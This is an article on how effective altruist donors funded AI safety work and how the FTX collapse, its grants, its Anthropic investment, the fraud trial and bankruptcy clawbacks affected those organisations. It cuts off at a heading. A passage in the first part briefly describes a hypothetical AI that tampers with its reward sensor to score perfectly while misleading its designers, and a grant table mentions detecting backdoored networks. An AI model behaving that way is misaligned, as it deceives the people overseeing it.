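# Effective altruism's funding scandals and their effect on AI safety organisations

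## Effective altruism, AI safety and their donors before 2022

Effective altruism is a movement, begun around 2009 to 2012, that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its donors have funded much of the work on making advanced artificial intelligence safe. One of them, Sam Bankman-Fried, made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. After the collapse, safety organisations faced lost income, legal claims on past grants and damaged reputations. Each organisation's exposure depended largely on arrangements that existed before FTX gave anything.

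### The movement and its ideas

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they think most effective. In 2011, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, set up a joint legal body and voted to name it the "Centre for Effective Altruism". Adherents compare causes as well as charities, asking where an extra dollar or year of work would do the most good, whoever benefits. For most of the movement's history, the largest share of the money has gone to global health.

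Earning to give means choosing a highly paid career in order to donate much of the income. One argument for it is that someone who earns $200,000 and gives away half can pay $50,000 each to two charity workers who might not otherwise have been hired, while a charity that misses out on hiring the donor can usually hire another good applicant. Bankman-Fried became the best-known example of someone earning to give.

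Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, for instance by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. It extends the movement's impartial concern for people far away to people not yet born. If future people count equally, and may vastly outnumber people alive now, even a small cut in the chance of extinction could outweigh a great deal of good done today. Many effective altruists doubt this, or accept it and still give to global health, because nobody can measure the result of preventing a catastrophe the way they can count deaths from malaria.

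Nolan and Forlini describe effective altruists who believe that advanced AI could well destroy humanity unless researchers find ways to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the movement's largest grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, made a funder's version of the argument in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, by how far others neglected them, and by whether money could achieve anything. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, would be developed within 20 years. He expected its effects to be good on the whole, but thought it could cause a global catastrophe through misuse by authoritarians or terrorists, or through accidents in which a capable system pursues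 a badly specified goal.

Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall. The case for working on the risk rested on expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. The possible loss was so large that a modest probability was enough. His main doubt had long been whether anyone could do useful work so early. He was swayed by the chance that the technology might come within 20 years, and by conversations in which he learned of technical problems that researchers could start on at once.

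### What safety organisations did, and who else would pay

An AI safety organisation works mainly to reduce serious harm from advanced AI, through technical research, policy work or training people. Technical researchers studied problems like one Karnofsky described, in which a program that learns by maximising a reward signal might, once capable enough, tamper with the sensor that reports the reward. It would then score perfectly while doing nothing its designers wanted, and earlier tests might not reveal the problem. Policy researchers asked what governments and companies should do if such systems came soon. Training programmes tried to increase the small number of people who could do either kind of research.

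In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California did almost all AI safety work. The Oxford institute concentrated on broad strategy, while MIRI pursued its own mathematical research programme. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), more than 50 organisations had some explicit safety programme by 2016, though MIRI, the largest research group, still had only seven research fellows. The table compares that survey's figures with later ones from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021).

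| Year | Sum for AI safety | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by organisations | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Spending, including some company research | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same (forecast) | Centre for Effective Altruism |
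| 2019 | About $40 million | Giving by effective altruist donors | 80,000 Hours |

Funding did grow, but by less than the table's 2019 figure suggests. The earlier figures count money when organisations spent it. For 2019, 80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, added a guess for everyone else, and warned readers to treat the result as extremely rough. Those three years include a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which would account for $10 million a year, a quarter of the total. OpenAI was then a non-profit, but its main business was building AI. Organisations devoted to safety probably had closer to $30 million between them.

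Effective altruists gave $416 million in 2019, about 10% of it to AI and 44% to global health. AI received a larger share of the movement's work than of its money, with the most engaged members devoting about 18% of their work to AI and 6% to global poverty.

Karnofsky found plenty of corporate and academic money for AI research in general but little for reducing AI's risks. Academic fields gave researchers few incentives to study those risks, and government funders seemed heavily constrained. Elon Musk had paid for most of a research programme run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, but had since turned to OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. The investor Peter Thiel had given in earlier years but appears to have stopped by 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Some people who had grown rich on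 cryptocurrency gave to MIRI in 2017, when cryptocurrency prices were high.

Karnofsky also saw few projects ready for funding and expected to spend staff time finding and building them. Most of the existing organisations already had ties to effective altruism and little overlap with mainstream machine learning. His team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and spoke with 25. Most had not spent much time on AI safety, though they were friendlier than he had expected. A conventional foundation looking for a proven field with established experts would have found neither. But neglect was one of the criteria effective altruists used to decide where to give, so a field that few others wanted to fund came to depend on them.

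### The main donors

The largest donor was Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started in 2011. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025) grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. Open Philanthropy's staff investigated and recommended grants, and Tuna and Moskovitz supplied most of the money. Its giving across all causes rose from around $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to $200–300 million by 2017.

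Jaan Tallinn, who made his money helping to build Skype, came second. Much of his giving went through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019 with about $2 million from another non-profit he had financed. Most of the fund's money still comes from Tallinn, but several evaluators assess applications separately and the fund combines their views.

Smaller donors could pool their money in the Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017. Its managers, some of them part-time, made grants to individuals and small projects that a large foundation would rarely have considered, including stipends for researchers working alone. Bigger funders also contributed to the fund, which made it less independent of them.

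In 2021 Open Philanthropy made about $68.5 million of AI grants, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund about $13.8 million and the Long-Term Future Fund a little over $3 million. Open Philanthropy therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the total, which includes some double counting because Tallinn's fund gave the Long-Term Future Fund $2.1 million that year. But $59 million of Open Philanthropy's grants went to two university centres, one for security policy at Georgetown and one for technical research at Berkeley. The rest came to less than $10 million, less than Tallinn's fund gave. For a small organisation outside those universities, Tallinn's money may have mattered as much as Moskovitz's.

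A few windfalls came from outside the regular funders. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency holder gave MIRI about $15.6 million, and the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million, which was many times what the regular funders spent on AI in a year.

The yearly sums also leave out money that was committed but not yet spent. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) put the wealth committed to effective altruist causes at about $46 billion in July 2021, give or take $10 billion. Good Ventures accounted for $22.5 billion and the founders of FTX, who had so far given only millions a year, for $16.5 billion. Together they held about 85% of the total. The same article warned that these fortunes depended heavily on Facebook shares and cryptocurrency, and that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash. It recommended that other donors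 hold assets that did not move with these. This is funding concentration in both its forms, dependence on one donor and dependence on donors whose wealth rises and falls together. The article's warning covered market risk but not fraud.

Donors were giving away only about 1% of this wealth each year. Leaders of the movement at a 2020 meeting thought the figure should be about 3%. They also wanted AI to receive 28% of the movement's combined money and labour, compared with the 13% that 80,000 Hours estimated it was receiving.

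### Grants and investments

A grant to a non-profit is a gift for a particular purpose. The funder can set conditions, ask for reports and decline to renew, but it owns nothing in return. An investor in a company receives shares, which may multiply in value or become worthless. The investor can sell them, and creditors can claim them if the investor goes bankrupt.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant of $10 million a year for three years and received no equity. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states, "This grant is not an investment." Open Philanthropy wanted influence. Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected that partnership to do more good than the money itself.

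Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company, and it raised money by selling shares. Tallinn led its first funding round and Moskovitz took part. From then on, some funders of safety research also stood to profit if Anthropic did well.

A grant creates a different difficulty, which Open Philanthropy described in a footnote to the OpenAI page. An organisation that gets most of its money from one funder may come to depend on that funder and answer mainly to it. Outsiders may then hold the funder responsible for whatever the organisation does. The funder must either give guidance that nobody else balances or leave the organisation with almost no accountability. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding because OpenAI had other income, but it added that this was "less true of other grantees in this space to date."

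### The same people on both sides

The OpenAI grant was Open Philanthropy's largest in AI up to then. The grant page discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its director, Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario and Daniela Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

Ties between grantmakers and AI safety organisations were common, though few were as close as that. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, had come from the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI. Oliver Habryka helped to choose the Long-Term Future Fund's grants while running Lightcone, which ran the discussion site LessWrong and received about $1.9 million from Tallinn's fund in 2021.

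Karnofsky saw such ties as an advantage. He argued that clumsy publicity or badly chosen research could turn AI researchers against the whole subject, and that a funder who knew everyone involved was less likely to make such mistakes. The field had also consisted of only two institutes in 2014, so a funder probably had few other places to find staff who understood the work. But Karnofsky worried about an "echo chamber" in which his advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced one another's views.

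Disclosure dealt with part of this problem. Under Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest rules, as posted online in 2025, grant staff are asked to list family, partners, close friends, mentors and past employers who overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. Such rules can keep someone from deciding on a friend's application, but they help less when nearly everyone qualified to criticise the field's main funder has taken its money or may one day want to.

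The Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects were also legally part of the same two charities, one British and one American, later called Effective Ventures (EV). Each project had its own staff, donors and website, but because they shared legal entities, a claim over money that one had received could tie up funds the others needed.

An organisation could therefore face legal or reputational risk from a donor it had turned down or never met. It might belong to the same charity as a project that had accepted the donor's money, or depend on grants from a pooled fund that the donor had paid into. Reputational damage could spread further than legal exposure, which was limited to particular payments and charities, because most safety groups had some link to effective altruism. An outsider who read that an effective altruist billionaire had committed fraud had little reason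 to ask which foundation had funded which group.

The FTX founders' money came through the same network. By the end of 2021, their new foundation had hired Nick Beckstead to run it. His previous job was making grants in this field at Open Philanthropy.

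## FTX's gifts to AI safety and the collapse of November 2022

### Cryptocurrency donors before FTX

Two other people with cryptocurrency fortunes had funded AI safety before Bankman-Fried gave on a large scale. One was Ben Delo, who co-founded BitMEX, an exchange where customers bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In 2019 he agreed to pay for some of the longtermist grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million in 2020, about $1.5 million of it came from Delo.

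American prosecutors charged Delo and his two co-founders later that year under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires financial firms to verify their customers' identities and guard against money laundering. According to The Wall Street Journal's *BitMEX Co-Founder Sentenced to Probation on U.S. Compliance Charge* (2022), Delo pleaded guilty to one count in February 2022, paid a $10 million penalty and received 30 months' probation that June. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Pardons BitMEX Crypto Exchange Co-Founder Arthur Hayes* (2025), his co-founders also pleaded guilty and received probation, and a judge fined the exchange $100 million in January 2025. Two months after the fine, President Trump pardoned all three founders. Reuters' *Trump pardons BitMEX co-founders, White House official says* reports that he also pardoned a former employee and a company that owned and ran the exchange.

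Delo's grantees faced little more than an awkward association. Prosecutors accused BitMEX's founders of failing to check their customers, not of taking customers' deposits. BitMEX also stayed in business, so no creditors tried to recover the money Delo had given away.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave far more, and his gift involved no fraud. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute tokens valued at about $665 million. The tokens were Shiba Inu, a joke currency whose developers had sent him half the total supply, unasked, as publicity. When the price soared that May, he gave away much of his holding, including a very large sum for Covid relief in India. The $665 million was a paper value, because selling so many tokens at once would have pushed the price down. The gift still let the institute open a $25 million grants programme that summer and pay for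 AI risk fellowships named after Buterin. He also gave MIRI cryptocurrency worth about $4.4 million that year.

### From earning to give to FTX

Bankman-Fried studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he took an interest in animal welfare and considered working for a charity. MacAskill met him for lunch near the campus and suggested that he might do more good by earning to give. Bankman-Fried interned at Jane Street, a trading firm, in the summer of 2013, joined it after graduating in 2014 and gave away about half his salary.

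In 2017 Bankman-Fried left Jane Street, worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism for about two months and then started a trading firm, Alameda Research. His co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, also came from the Centre. Jaan Tallinn and another investor, Luke Ding, supplied early money. In one of its first successful trades, Alameda bought bitcoin in the United States and sold it in Japan, where the price was higher, and at its height the firm was moving up to $25 million a day. A group of senior staff left in 2018 after a dispute with Bankman-Fried.

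Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019. Customers deposited dollars or cryptocurrency and traded through its website, and FTX charged them fees. He kept about 90% of Alameda, which also traded on FTX, so he controlled both an exchange that held other people's money and a firm that wanted money to trade with. Investors valued FTX at $32 billion in January 2022, a month before its foundation opened its main grant programme.

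### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund launched at the end of February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation, which Bankman-Fried mainly financed. Beckstead led the initial team, which also included MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit joined a few months later. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million, and possibly up to $1 billion, by the end of the year, according to *Future Fund*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Even the lower figure was well above the $68.5 million that Open Philanthropy had granted for AI in 2021, though the fund also meant to pay for work on pandemics, economic growth and other causes.

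A staff of four or five could not investigate hundreds of projects the way a conventional foundation would. The fund presented this as a strength and said its main aim for 2022 was to test new ways of giving away money on a large scale.

The Future Fund began with an open call. It gave applicants three weeks to respond to a list of project ideas and promised most of them a decision within 14 days. More than 1,700 applied. In its June update, the Future Fund (2022) reported that it had decided all but around 12% of the cases within about two weeks and had funded 69 applications, or 4% of the total. Staff had hoped to attract company founders from outside the movement, but most of the applications that interested them came from effective altruists or people already working on the fund's causes. A commenter on the update objected that three weeks was too short for outsiders with full-time jobs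 to plan a project, which seems a fair explanation.

Staff were more pleased with regranting, which gave chosen individuals a budget to grant at their own discretion. The Future Fund (2022) began with 21 regrantors, most with between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend in about six months. By early April it had more than 100, some with as little as $100,000. It set aside over $100 million for them. Staff checked regrantors' recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community, and usually approved them within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later backed the same projects itself.

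In one case, a regrantor came across a paper on biological weapons by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and proposed paying him to work on biosecurity policy. Leach had a job offer from a law firm and had to answer it soon. The fund approved a grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted the grant.

The Future Fund judged that most regrants went to opportunities it would otherwise have missed, and that it would probably have made about 80% of them by value without deferring to the regrantor. These were staff impressions after less than four months, too early for most projects to have produced anything. More than half the regrantors had made no grants.

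The fund did not publish a list of regrantors. Several commenters defended this, arguing that applicants would flatter or pester anyone known to have a budget. One of them also acknowledged that it increased the risk of nepotism and reduced accountability. Regranting was designed to rely on the personal ties already common between the movement's grantmakers and their applicants.

Staff made the remaining grants themselves, to projects they already knew. These were few but large, including $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another longtermist grantmaker, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The table gives the Future Fund's figures as of mid-June 2022, which are rounded, so the rows do not add up exactly.

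| How the fund chose | Grants and investments | Total | AI grants | Total for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

### What AI safety received

AI made up 29% of the fund's grants by number but 15% by value. AI grants totalled $20 million, compared with $30 million for preventing and recovering from catastrophes such as pandemics and $34 million for building up effective altruism. The table below lists some recipients whose work bore on AI safety, with the Future Fund's descriptions of them. "Alignment" here means getting AI systems to do what their designers intend.

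| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5 million | Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model |
| Lightcone | $2 million | The LessWrong site, events and office space |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1.5 million | Alignment theory, with students and collaborators |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1 million | Two researchers on skilled immigration and AI policy |
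| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | A nine-week summer course for up to 100 students |
| AI Impacts | Up to $250,000 | Repeating a survey of AI researchers' forecasts |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Prizes for finding networks that will suddenly change behaviour |

The table omits some large recipients. According to later court filings, FTX paid the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, $6.5 million between May and September 2022. The FTX Foundation gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano.

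The fund also made small grants to individuals. It gave more than 20 university students between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research, mostly on AI safety, and made more than 30 grants for training or changing careers. Across all causes, 119 of its 262 grants were below $50,000, and these totalled about $2 million. Someone who had left a job because of a $40,000 grant probably had no reserves or second funder to fall back on, whereas an established organisation might.

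The fund's AI grants mattered more to small safety groups than their share of its budget suggests. The fund committed $20 million to AI in less than four months, which was more than Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in all of 2021 and about twice what Open Philanthropy gave for AI that year, excluding grants to two university centres. For many groups and individuals, FTX quickly became one of the two or three funders worth applying to.

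Sources give several totals for the Future Fund, most of which differ because of their dates or what they include. The total for mid-June was $132 million in 262 grants, including regrants. The $160 million figure dates from 1 September. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), which relays the fund's own statement, gives the $160 million as the amount committed by staff and adds over $50 million from regrantors, for a total of $210 million.

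Adding the two figures is right only if the $160 million excluded regrants, which the earlier figures suggest it did. In June, staff-led grants and the open call together came to about $100 million in 94 grants. The fund associated the later $160 million with about 110 recipients, which fits growth from those 94 grants far better than growth from the June total of 262, which included regrants. The EA Forum's entry puts the fund's lifetime grants at only about $100 million, which is close to the June total without regrants and looks too low for the whole period.

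All these are commitments, and FTX may never have paid some of the money. They include investments, such as $10 million in HelixNano, a vaccine company, and $1 million in Manifold Markets, a site for betting on future events with play money.

The June update supports a figure of only $20 million for the fund's AI grants, though later accounts often give about $30 million. The higher figure is plausible for the fund's whole life, because AI grants would have reached about $32 million by September if they kept their 15% share as the total rose to $210 million. That estimate depends on the fund's own categories. Lightcone's grant, for example, could reasonably count as AI safety or as support for the effective altruism community.

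### The investment in Anthropic

People also cite a far larger figure, about $530 million, for the amount FTX put into AI safety. About 94% of that total is the $500 million that Bankman-Fried's companies invested in Anthropic in 2022, and the rest is the Future Fund's roughly $30 million.

The $500 million made up most of a $580 million funding round that Anthropic announced in April 2022. Anthropic did safety research, but it also needed large sums for the computing power to build and sell AI models. FTX received shares in return, and its bankruptcy managers later sold them at a large profit to repay creditors. But the managers could recover a grant to Levine or the Center for AI Safety only by asking or suing for it.

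A starting estimate of what AI safety organisations lost when FTX failed is therefore tens of millions of dollars, plus whatever the fund would have gone on to give. Bankman-Fried's $530 million investment in Anthropic was about 25 times what his fund had committed to AI by June.

### Political donations

Bankman-Fried also became one of the largest political donors in the United States. He gave $5.2 million to groups supporting Joe Biden in 2020. In the 2022 elections he gave about $39.8 million to Democratic causes, more than any individual except George Soros. Of that, $27 million went to Protect Our Future, a committee that backed Democratic candidates it expected to take pandemic prevention seriously. His brother Gabriel ran a related lobbying group, Guarding Against Pandemics.

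Protect Our Future spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn in a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon, which he lost. Flynn had never held elected office. He had worked on AI policy at the Future of Humanity Institute and at Georgetown, both of which effective altruist donors had funded. Months before FTX failed, the race showed outsiders that one donor's money could bring a little-known effective altruist into national politics.

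Public records show only $262,200 in donations to Republican campaigns in the same period. Bankman-Fried later said he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats, but had given the Republican money through groups that do not have to name their donors because he expected hostile coverage from liberal journalists. Prosecutors alleged that he and his colleagues had made more than 300 illegal donations, some in other people's names. They dropped a separate campaign finance charge in July 2023 because the Bahamas had not agreed to it when extraditing him. The following month they accused him in a revised indictment of using $100 million of customers' money for political contributions, as part of the wider fraud.

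### How customers' money reached Alameda

FTX's customers had reason to believe that their deposits remained theirs. Alameda obtained the money in two ways.

The simpler one arose because FTX at first had no bank account. A customer who wanted to deposit $1,000 wired it to an account that Alameda controlled. FTX's website then showed a balance of $1,000, but the dollars stayed with Alameda. FTX kept an internal record of what Alameda owed, but not in Alameda's main trading account, where staff would normally look for its debts. By 2022 the debt had reached about $8 billion.

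Alameda could also borrow through its account on the exchange. Many FTX customers traded with borrowed money, as is common. They had to post collateral, and if their losses nearly used it up, FTX's software automatically sold their holdings. This protected the customers whose money the traders had borrowed. Engineers exempted Alameda from these rules and testified that Bankman-Fried had told them to. Its balance could fall below zero without triggering a sale, and its credit limit eventually reached $65 billion. Customers held about $16 billion on the whole exchange, so Alameda could borrow all of it without reaching the limit.

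Alameda's accounts looked healthier than they were partly because of FTT, a token FTX had created. Holders of FTT paid lower trading fees, and FTX used some of its revenue to buy tokens back, which supported the price. Alameda owned a very large number of them. Only a small fraction changed hands on a normal day, yet Alameda valued its whole holding at the market price and offered FTT to outside lenders as collateral. Lenders who accepted it were in effect relying on FTX's success. If customers lost faith in the exchange, the token's price would collapse just when Alameda most needed to sell.

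Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply in May and June 2022, and lenders asked Alameda to repay them. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money. She also described preparing seven versions of Alameda's balance sheet so that he could choose one that hid the borrowing from a lender. Alameda made these repayments in the same weeks that the Future Fund was adding up its first $132 million of grants.

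Bankman-Fried disputed this at trial, saying that he had asked only for protection against mistaken automatic sales and had not known how his engineers had arranged it. He said he knew that Alameda had borrowed around $2 billion through the account, but had learned of the $8 billion only in October or November 2022. Some of his former colleagues conceded that he might not have known exactly how the bank deposits moved, but they testified that he alone was in charge of both companies. The jury did not accept his account, and the appeals court later wrote that he had been "using FTX as his own personal piggy bank".

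### The run on the exchange

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of a leaked Alameda balance sheet, on which FTT was the largest holding. On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, who ran the rival exchange Binance, announced that it would sell its FTT. Binance had received the tokens, worth about $529 million, when it sold its stake in FTX.

FTT's price fell, and customers hurried to withdraw their money. By Bankman-Fried's account, they asked for about $5 billion in one day. FTX could not pay them all because Alameda had spent much of their deposits or tied them up in investments that it could not sell quickly.

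Binance agreed on 8 November to buy FTX, subject to an inspection of its books, and FTT lost 80% of its value that day. Binance withdrew the next day, citing reports that FTX had mishandled customers' funds. On 11 November FTX, Alameda and more than 130 related companies filed for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried resigned. John J. Ray III, who had overseen the recovery of assets after the energy company Enron collapsed, took over. He told the bankruptcy court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

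The judge at Bankman-Fried's sentencing said customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). The often-quoted $8 billion therefore covers only customers' losses, out of a total of about $11 billion.

### Resignations, unpaid grants and emergency money

The whole Future Fund team resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy. Its members said in a joint public statement that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about whether the businesses funding them were legitimate. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. One signatory was MacAskill, who had suggested about a decade earlier that Bankman-Fried earn to give.

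After the collapse, some grantees who had received all their money had to worry that the bankrupt company would ask for it back. Others had a written commitment but no payment, or had spent a first instalment and were waiting for another. The company no longer had a reason to make gifts, so those still owed money could at best claim as creditors alongside customers who had lost their savings. In June, the Future Fund had also counted about $25 million in further grants that it was likely to make soon.

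Other funders offered help within days. Nonlinear, a small non-profit that supported new AI safety projects, announced emergency grants of up to about $10,000 for people who could not otherwise pay their rent or staff. Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees in its longtermist areas. It would consider people whose FTX money had never arrived and people who wanted to set aside what they had received in case they had to return it. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund pointed applicants to an existing scheme for quick grants.

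None of them could replace what FTX had been expected to give. Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would pause most new longtermist commitments, including those on AI, while it worked out how much more selective it had to be. It did so partly because FTX's failure would leave many more applicants competing for Open Philanthropy's money, and partly because its own donors' wealth had fallen. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had lost about two-thirds of their value since the start of the year.

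The two fortunes that made up about 85% of the movement's wealth in 2021 had shrunk together, as 80,000 Hours had warned they might. A fall in technology and cryptocurrency prices had weakened both before fraud destroyed one of them. The emergency money came largely from Good Ventures and Tallinn, so many groups that had briefly had a choice of large funders went back to those two.

### The criminal cases

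Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December 2022, and he was extradited to the United States for trial. He spent most of the following months on bail at his parents' home. Judge Lewis Kaplan revoked his bail in August 2023, after Bankman-Fried had given a reporter some of Ellison's private writings, which the judge saw as probable witness tampering.

Ellison and two other senior colleagues, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, had already pleaded guilty to fraud and conspiracy. All three testified against Bankman-Fried at his trial, which began on 3 October 2023. On 2 November the jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Prosecutors then dropped a planned second trial on charges that included bribery and bank fraud, arguing that a prompt sentence would better serve the public interest.

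Prosecutors asked for 40 to 50 years in prison. On 28 March 2024 Judge Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan found that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly lied on the witness stand. By the time of the sentencing it seemed likely that customers would recover much of their money, but Neumeister notes that Kaplan refused to give Bankman-Fried credit for this.

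In September 2024, Kaplan sentenced Ellison to two years in prison, a far shorter sentence than Bankman-Fried's. Her lawyers and the prosecutors had both stressed how much she had helped the case, but Kaplan thought the fraud too serious for her to avoid prison altogether. She began serving the sentence that November and left federal custody in early 2026. Wang and Singh, who had also cooperated, received no prison time.

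On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the judge should have let him show the jury that his investments were sound and would have repaid everyone in time. Three judges rejected this argument on 12 June 2026. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), they held that prosecutors did not need to prove that he intended his customers to lose money. The fraud was complete once he moved their deposits to Alameda, even if he firmly believed he could return them. Under that rule, the later rise in value of assets such as the Anthropic shares does not affect his guilt.

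Bankman-Fried has also sought a new trial and a pardon. A judge refused him a new trial before the appeal ruling. In a prison interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in March 2025, he stressed his donations to Republicans, apparently with a pardon in mind. Grinstein (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon*, reported from the Justice Department's database that he formally applied for one in June 2026. He lost his appeal the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). He may have applied for the wrong kind of pardon. Hoffman (2026), in *Bankman-Fried Petitions for Pardon To Overturn ‘Captain Ahab’ Judge*, points out that he chose a category of clemency that takes effect only after a prisoner has served the sentence. The president could still pardon him, because presidents need not follow the department's categories.

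In September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he wants the justices to decide whether juries in cases like his should hear evidence about victims' losses, and whether the $11 billion forfeiture is unconstitutional. The petition still appeared to be pending in early December 2026, and he remained in prison.

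## Bankruptcy claims on grants, and FTX's Anthropic shares

While prosecutors pursued Bankman-Fried, John J. Ray III and his lawyers were collecting money for the people FTX owed. They managed the bankruptcy estate, which is everything the bankrupt companies still owned or could recover. They sold FTX's investments, including its shares in Anthropic, and pursued clawbacks, which are legal claims to recover money a bankrupt company paid out before it failed. Some of these claims were against charities that had known nothing of the fraud.

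### How a charity can lose a gift

Suppose a company owes its customers $100, has only $60 and gives $10 of that to a charity. The customers now have $50 to share, so in effect they have paid for the gift without agreeing to it. American bankruptcy law therefore often lets the bankruptcy estate take the $10 back through two kinds of claim, even if the charity acted honestly.

A preference claim covers payments to creditors in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, so its 90 days began in mid-August. The rule is meant to stop a failing company from paying a few creditors in full while the rest get little. The estate has to show that the payment settled an existing debt. An instalment due under a signed grant agreement might meet that test, but a gift that FTX had no obligation to make probably would not. In the first days after the filing, some lawyers told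 grantees to expect a demand for anything they had received in those 90 days, while others thought preference claims were very unlikely to apply.

Section 548 of the federal Bankruptcy Code allows a bankrupt company's estate to recover fraudulent transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. The estate can also use state laws, many of which allow four years. The recipient need not have taken part in any fraud. The estate can show either that the company made the payment intending to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that the company, whatever its intent, was insolvent and did not get "reasonably equivalent value" in return. A gift brings the giver almost nothing of financial value, so the second kind of claim usually depends on whether the company was already insolvent.

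A charity that took a grant in good faith and did the work may still have to return the money, because good faith protects a recipient only to the extent that it gave the company value. A paper on AI alignment brought FTX no money. A charity could argue that its work had improved FTX's reputation, though that benefit would be hard to value. The Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998 protects some donations from individuals, but it does not cover gifts from companies or gifts from donors who intended to defraud creditors.

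FTX paid grants from several accounts, which complicated the claims. Some money came from the FTX Foundation, a non-profit outside the bankruptcy, and some came directly from Alameda or related companies. The estate can pursue money that passed through an intermediary, but a later recipient can keep the money if it gave something of value in return, in good faith and without knowing that the original payment could be challenged. This probably protects a charity's landlord, suppliers and staff. A group that had only received a grant through the Foundation had a weaker case.

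Take an imaginary safety group that received three gifts from FTX or Alameda.

| Payment | Claims available | What the estate would need to show | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Preference; federal and state fraudulent transfer | Insolvency, which the missing $8 billion makes easy | High |
| January 2021 | Federal and state fraudulent transfer | Insolvency or intent to defraud, 22 months before the filing | Uncertain |
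| 2019 | State fraudulent transfer | Insolvency or intent in FTX's first year | Low |

The chances are rough estimates, since most large grantees settled and judges seldom had to rule on these points. The federal two-year period began on 11 November 2020, so the January 2021 payment falls just inside it. The estate would have pointed out that Alameda held FTX customers' dollars in its own bank accounts. The group could have replied that cryptocurrency prices were rising fast and that Alameda probably owned enough to cover its debts. The 2019 payment falls inside a four-year state period, but proving that Alameda was insolvent so early would have been difficult and expensive.

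### Effective Ventures

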